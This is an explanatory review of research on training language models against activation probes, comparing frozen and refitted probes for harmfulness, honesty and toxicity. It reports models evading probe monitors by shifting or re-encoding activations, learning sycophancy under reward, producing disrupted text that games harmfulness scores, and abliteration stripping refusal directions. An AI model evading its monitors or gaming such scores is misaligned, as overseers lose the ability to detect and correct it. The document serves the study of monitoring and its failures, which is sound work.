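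*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, an earlier method with the same goal, as a contest between a linear predictor meant to recover a concept and a linear transformation meant to prevent this. *LEACE* replaces the contest with a direct calculation. A further method, SPLINCE, also preserves the covariance between the activations and the label for the network's main task.

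Training has no such formula, and small leftover differences can add up. Suppose lies and honest answers differ by only 0.05 standard deviations in each of 4,000 independent, normally distributed entries. Any single entry would be almost useless, with an AUROC of about 0.51, but a probe that weights all the entries equally in the right direction would have an AUROC of about 0.99. Even a probe built from the difference between the averages of 750 lies and 750 honest answers would reach about 0.94. Critics of probe training have suggested that a policy could evade a probe by spreading a property thinly over many directions, but this works only if the differences become very small or the auditor has few labels.

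### Whether the task still needs the property

Whether training removes a property or only re-encodes it depends largely on whether the policy's answers still depend on it. Belrose and colleagues note that a network's output can't contain more information about a property than the activations it is computed from. If the answers depend on a property, the activations must carry information about it at every stage between the input and the answer, though not necessarily at the one token that a probe reads. Training can make the property unreadable to linear probes, but can't remove it without changing the answers.

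A policy might earn extra reward by flattering some users and correcting others. To do this well, it has to distinguish the users who prefer flattery, so its activations must still carry that information somewhere. If flattery earns nothing extra, the policy can stop flattering without losing reward, and it no longer needs to tell the users apart. Training could then remove the trace of that distinction too, as gradient reversal removed some of the traces of product categories. Losing the trace would matter less then, because the flattery would also be gone.

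Elazar and Goldberg's tasks fall between these extremes. An author's race or age isn't needed to judge a tweet's sentiment, but the words that reveal race or age can also help predict sentiment. Adding the adversary lowered main-task accuracy by about two to three points in three of the four settings and made almost no difference in the fourth.

A 2026 experiment used a small artificial network that needed a certain variable for its task. Training defeated a linear probe for that variable, even though the probe was refitted every two steps. A separately fitted probe reached an AUROC of only 0.62, while later layers still used the variable. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can also behave harmfully while probes classify their activations as harmless. But on the complex task of writing SQL, a language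 for querying databases, evading the monitors made the model perform worse.

Such a performance penalty could decide whether refitting helps. Suppose a lie earns a policy 0.2 more reward than an honest answer, detection subtracts 0.5, and a linear shift in the activations doesn't reduce task performance. The policy then does best against a frozen probe by lying and shifting its activations, which keeps the 0.2. Refitting the probe removes that option. If the remaining way to hide, a nonlinear encoding, reduces task performance by 0.3, a hidden lie earns 0.1 less than an honest answer and an open lie earns 0.3 less, so the policy does best by being honest. But if a lie earns 0.4 more before any penalty, a hidden lie still earns 0.1 more than an honest answer, and refitting favours a policy that is both dishonest and hard to probe. This assumes that training finds the best option, but in practice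 it may settle on whichever is easiest to reach.

A policy could also keep the bad behaviour but lose the property that the probe was built to detect. Suppose it learns by rote to give a flattering but false answer to a common question. At first it may compare the answer with what it represents as true, but it can repeat the answer without that comparison. If training removes the comparison, the answer is still false, but a dishonesty probe has nothing to detect. The limit on removing information applies only to the distinctions that the answers depend on, and these may not include whether the policy represents its own statement as false.

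How strongly refitting pushes towards any of these outcomes depends on how the probe's score reaches the policy. Gradient reversal passes a gradient directly into the activations. When the score is only a number in the reward, refitting the probe doesn't add such a gradient, so any loss of readability would have to come from indirect effects. Nanda suspects that these effects would cause serious problems only if the developer also retrained the probe regularly. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) tried periodic retraining with this kind of reward and found that it made little difference to how often policies ended up honest.

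## What happened when language models were trained against refitted probes

A team at ETH Zurich and several institutes in Tübingen found that refitting made a large difference when they backpropagated through the probe instead of using its score only in the reward. They published the results in September 2026 as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

### The models and the loss

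The team needed models that misbehaved from the start, because a model that already refuses harmful requests has little harmful behavior to train away. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused because they had removed the directions in its activations that drive refusal, a procedure called abliteration. For honesty, they used an unmodified Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

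The harmfulness probes were trained on BeaverTails, a public dataset of answers labeled for safety. The honesty probe was trained on a set of instructed lies and honest answers from the Liars' Bench dataset, and the policy's prompts came from the same set.

At each step the policy answered 16 prompts, half of them harmful (or, for honesty, meant to elicit lies) and half ordinary. The probe gave every token in the answers a raw score z = w·h + b, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. The loss for each token was

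max(0, 1 + z)

This is a hinge loss. A token with z = 2 has a loss of 3, a token with z = −0.5 has a loss of 0.5, and a token at −1 or below has zero loss, so the loss stops pushing a token's score down once it is safely on the benign side. A KL penalty, with a coefficient of 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models, kept the policy close to the original model on ordinary exchanges. The objective did not reward good answers to harmful requests.

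Besides the single linear probe, the team tried a nonlinear probe, which has a curved boundary because it first passes the activations through a small extra layer. They also tried sets of probes that flag a token if any member does. Varying the number of nonlinear probes in a set from 1 to 64 made little difference, and so did replacing the hinge loss with the logistic loss. It mattered much more whether, after each policy step, the team left the probe frozen, continued training it from its current weights, or retrained it from scratch.

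### Frozen and refitted probes compared

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. The team measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how much an answer would help someone cause harm. On the 100 prompts used to track training, the score stayed above 0.40 in every frozen-probe run, but it fell much further with refitted probes.

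The team then picked one checkpoint from each run, the least harmful one that kept at least 95 per cent of the original model's average score on three tests of general ability. They tested these checkpoints on 40 new harmful prompts:

| Probe during training | Mistral, one linear | Mistral, 16 nonlinear | Llama, one linear | Llama, 16 nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
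| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Frozen probes did help a little. Neither refitting method was consistently better, and with 40 prompts a difference such as 0.22 versus 0.10 may not mean much. But the gap between frozen and refitted probes was large for both models and both types of probe.

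Refitting helps because it can undo a shift that changes every score equally. Suppose the stored harmful texts and the policy's own harmful answers score 2, while the stored harmless texts score −2. If training shifts the activations so that every score drops by 3, the policy's harmful answers score −1 and the loss is zero. A frozen probe then provides no further training signal. A refitted probe raises its bias b by 3, which returns the scores to 2 and −2 and restores the original loss. To lower the loss permanently, the policy has to give its own answers activations like those of the stored harmless texts. One way to do that is to write harmless answers.

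The improvement also survived two standard attacks. In one, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer so that it starts by agreeing. This raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, from 0.09 to 0.59, while the Llama models trained against continuously updated probes scored 0.14 and 0.07 under the same attack. However, neither attack was designed for models trained against probes, and the team doesn't claim that the models are secure.

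#### Honesty

Qwen3-14B's honesty score on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to 0.63 when it was trained against a single linear probe, to 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear ones. On prompts that asked for disinformation, the single probe raised the score from 0.17 to 0.50. On questions about statistics, the single probe made no difference, but the nonlinear set raised the score from 0.60 to 0.90.

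The honesty results are less secure than those for harmfulness. The team chose the most honest checkpoint using the same 100 MASK prompts on which they report its score, which probably exaggerates the gain somewhat. All the honesty results also come from continuously updated probes, so they don't show how much of the improvement depended on updating.

The training's success on MASK is still surprising, because before training, a probe fitted to the staged lies was only mediocre at detecting the dishonesty there. A probe may therefore be useful for training in settings where it isn't accurate enough for monitoring, perhaps because honesty learned in training generalizes to new prompts better than the probe's weights do.

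### Whether the property stayed readable

The team fitted new linear probes to the checkpoints and tested them on unseen labelled examples. For models trained with continuously updated probes, the new probes' AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models.

Refitting the probe made harmfulness hardly any harder to read than freezing it did. When Mistral trained against a single linear probe, fresh probes scored 0.88 after training with a frozen probe, 0.87 with continuous updating and 0.88 with retraining from scratch. The largest drop in any harmfulness run was 0.04. These figures are for the most readable layer. Harmfulness also stayed readable at other layers, except that retraining from scratch made it harder to read at some later ones. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness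 Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a related 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares the same three treatments of the probe and reports that fresh linear probes still work at every layer.

The property stayed readable over a few dozen rounds of refitting, although Nanda had feared that repeated refitting would gradually make it unreadable. The result also held on other kinds of text. The team tested fresh probes on answers to the policy's training prompts, on the benchmark prompts, and on data unrelated to either. Most AUROCs moved by 0.02 or less. Two of the larger drops followed training against the nonlinear set, from 0.97 to 0.91 on Mistral's training prompts and from 0.73 to 0.69 on MASK. With only 100 examples in each class, a change of 0.04 could be due to chance.

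However, much of the text in these tests did not come from the trained policy. The main harmfulness test used stored BeaverTails answers, and the original model wrote the answers to the training prompts. The results show that the trained networks still distinguish harmful from harmless text when they read it. They are weaker evidence on whether a probe would recognise a new kind of harmful answer that the policy had learned to write.

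### Whether nonsense counts as improvement

The models became less harmful, but they rarely learned to refuse. At the selected checkpoints, explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of responses to harmful prompts. Some answers quietly changed the subject to something benign or treated the request as innocent. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as a program for breaking into a network that had only a comment where the working code should go.

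A large share of the responses, especially from Mistral, were what the team calls "disrupted text". When asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, one model wrote an introductory sentence and then counted up from 1. Such an answer gets a very low harmfulness score, so the score alone can't show whether a model has learned better behaviour or breaks down on certain topics.

This is an improvement if the only measure is how often a model helps somebody do harm. But a developer would prefer a clear refusal, which people can recognize, to plausible but faulty instructions, which they may try to follow. The underlying problem, which the team acknowledges, is that a probe loss doesn't specify what a good response looks like.

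Wong and colleagues found a similar failure in a few of their programming runs, sometimes along with evasion of the probe. In the runs that collapsed into useless answers under a probe penalty, the trained policy's activations scored 0.62 lower on average than the original model's on the same text, so the useless answers avoided the penalty partly because the activations had shifted. The same comparison on disrupted answers from the harmfulness runs would show whether the probe also scores the original model's activations as harmless.

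Training only slightly worsened the models' performance in ordinary use. On 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, the harmfulness-trained models refused at most 6 per cent, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for the original models. Llama's accuracy at following detailed instructions fell from 0.58 to about 0.50 after training with refitted probes.

The new behaviour withstood abliteration. Abliteration raised the harmfulness score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the checkpoints trained with continuously updated probes by no more than 0.07. However, training the probe-trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations removed the improvement. One model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama's barely changed. The probe-trained models had evidently kept the ability to give harmful answers.

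The honesty results are more clearly an improvement. Qwen3-14B's answers stayed coherent and relevant. When asked for a social media post listing proofs that the Earth is flat, the trained model listed the usual claims and rebutted them. The results probably differ because Qwen could already answer honestly when not pressed to lie, so training only had to make an existing behaviour more common, whereas the two harmful models had either lost the tendency to refuse or never had it.

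### Toxicity, preference pairs and a direct penalty

Wehner and Fritz offer a second test of readability, because they fitted fresh probes after training against frozen ones. They compared two methods.

In the preference method, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment. A text classifier or a probe scored the replies for toxicity, and direct preference optimisation trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. Some runs used the average score of ten probes, each fitted to a different sample of replies. In the direct-penalty method, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while the loss penalised activations that the probe scored as toxic.

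| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes' AUROC | Held-out probes' AUROC | Fresh probes' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
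| Imitation, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

All three preference runs reduced toxicity from a starting rate of 23 per cent. No gradient passed through the probe in these runs, so one would expect it to do little damage to readability. Surprisingly, the text classifier did a lot of damage. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer replies with low probe scores encourages the model to preserve the features the probe reads, whereas training with a text classifier does not.

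A simpler explanation is that the gap between 0.926 and 0.770 may be due to chance. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the classifier-trained model produced only 11 toxic replies. If Wehner and Fritz measured AUROC on a sample of about that size, two badly misranked toxic replies could account for the whole gap. Each experiment was run only once, so the ranking of the three preference runs could easily change in a repeat. The safer conclusion is that choosing preference pairs with a probe didn't make fresh probes noticeably worse.

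Wehner and Fritz also point out that high readability is ambiguous. A model whose activations would still reveal toxicity may have stopped representing toxic content internally, or it may still do so while writing politely.

The direct penalty had little effect on behaviour. Training the model to imitate toxic comments raised the rate of toxic replies from 22 to 38 per cent, and adding the probe penalty lowered it only to 35. In separate runs with ten probes, penalty weights up to a thousand times as large brought the rate no lower than 32 per cent. With a single probe, the penalty slightly lowered the training probe's AUROC, but fresh probes did as well as they did without it. Wehner and Fritz think the scores of toxic and harmless replies fell together and kept their order, as happened in the frozen-probe runs on Mistral and Llama. In both studies, passing a gradient through a frozen probe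 had little effect on behaviour or on how well probes could read the activations.

### What to expect from longer training on a plain reward

A developer using a probe in large-scale reinforcement learning would probably add its numeric score to the reward and train for hundreds or thousands of steps on tasks where misbehaviour can earn reward. The refitted-probe runs on Mistral, Llama and Qwen differ from this in several ways, which would not all shift the results in the same direction.

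#### A number instead of a gradient

A plain reward puts no direct pressure on the activations, so it should keep the property more readable than a direct gradient would, but it should be less effective at changing behaviour. In the harmfulness runs, the policy wrote only 400 answers to harmful prompts over 50 steps. That was enough because a direct gradient gives, for every token, the change in activations that would lower the loss, whereas a plain reward gives one number per answer. Wong and colleagues, who used plain rewards, drew 256 answers per step for 400 steps, or about 100,000 in all.

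A plain reward also reinforces only answers that the policy already samples. Suppose a policy gives a harmless answer to 1 per cent of harmful requests. Eight samples then include at least one harmless answer only 8 per cent of the time. Otherwise all eight are harmful, and the reward reinforces whichever one the probe scores lowest. A direct gradient can push the policy away from harmful answers before it has ever sampled a harmless one.

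#### Refitting on stored text

Refitting the probe on the same labelled text throughout training should work less well when the probe's score is a plain reward, with no gradient reaching the activations. Misleading text is then the main danger, and refitting on the same text corrects only for shifted activations. This may be why Taufeeque and colleagues gained so little from periodic retraining. Over a longer run, the stored text should also become less like the policy's answers, unless the developer keeps adding newly labelled ones.

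#### Misbehaviour that pays

The harmful models lost no reward when they stopped helping with harmful requests, because there was no task reward and the KL penalty applied only to ordinary exchanges. Training should be less effective when misbehaviour earns reward, because every step then reinforces the behaviour that the probe penalises.

Wong and colleagues tested a fairly mild case. Their model answered patients' medical questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested a right or wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. Despite the lower reward, the model learned to agree with patients who were wrong, presumably because agreeing is easier than finding the correct diagnosis. A simple penalty from a frozen sycophancy probe did not reduce this sycophancy at all.

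Wong and colleagues then used easier questions, lowered the probe's threshold and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Together these changes reduced sycophantic answers by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. So a probe can still help when training rewards misbehaviour, but this one needed several changes to the training setup, even though honest answers received more reward. Nobody has tested whether refitting the probe would have helped here.

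The policy's activations could be somewhat more likely to stay readable in such cases, because a policy that misbehaves only where that earns reward has to keep track of where those situations are.

#### More steps

The harmfulness runs lasted at most 50 policy updates and the honesty runs 30. Longer training should put readability at greater risk, but runs this short provide little evidence of how much greater. The team checked fresh probes after eight harmfulness runs with refitting, or at most 400 rounds in total. If each round had a 0.1 per cent chance of making the property unreadable, there would be about a two in three chance of seeing no loss in 400 rounds, but a 63 per cent chance of a loss in a run of 1,000. This assumes that the risk stays constant, while Nanda thinks it builds up.

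Some problems also take longer than 50 steps to appear. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the policy collapsed into useless answers only after about 250 steps. Ordinary drift adds to the risk. Ravulapalli and Chadha saw even a refitted probe lose accuracy during a long coding run that had no probe in its reward.

More training steps don't always put more pressure on the policy. The hinge loss gives no gradient once every token is past the margin, and a plain reward gives no training signal when all the answers to a prompt earn the same amount. When Wong and colleagues extended their runs on easier programming problems from 400 to 800 steps, the results barely changed. A long run is most dangerous when the task keeps bringing the misbehaviour back, because the probe then keeps supplying a training signal.

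Training for more steps may not help much. In two of the honesty runs, the best checkpoints came at steps 17 and 18 of 30. Some harmfulness runs had to stop before step 50 because the model had lost more than a fifth of its general ability.

#### Training all the weights

The team trained LoRA adapters of rank 64, so each weight matrix could change along at most 64 independent directions. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter has about 3 per cent as many parameters as the matrix. Training all the weights would give the policy more ways to rearrange its activations, which should make them somewhat harder for a probe to read.

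This difference probably matters least. Rotating activations within a single plane takes only a rank-two change to a matrix, so a rank-64 adapter has more than enough capacity to move one probed direction. Wong and colleagues used rank-32 adapters and still saw activations shift away from the probe.

Training all of the model's weights, rather than just an adapter, might make the improvement last longer. One of the team's explanations for why 400 harmless conversations undid the safety training is that they overwrote the adapter's small change to the weights. The team didn't test this, and a larger change might be just as easy to undo if the model's harmful abilities remained intact.
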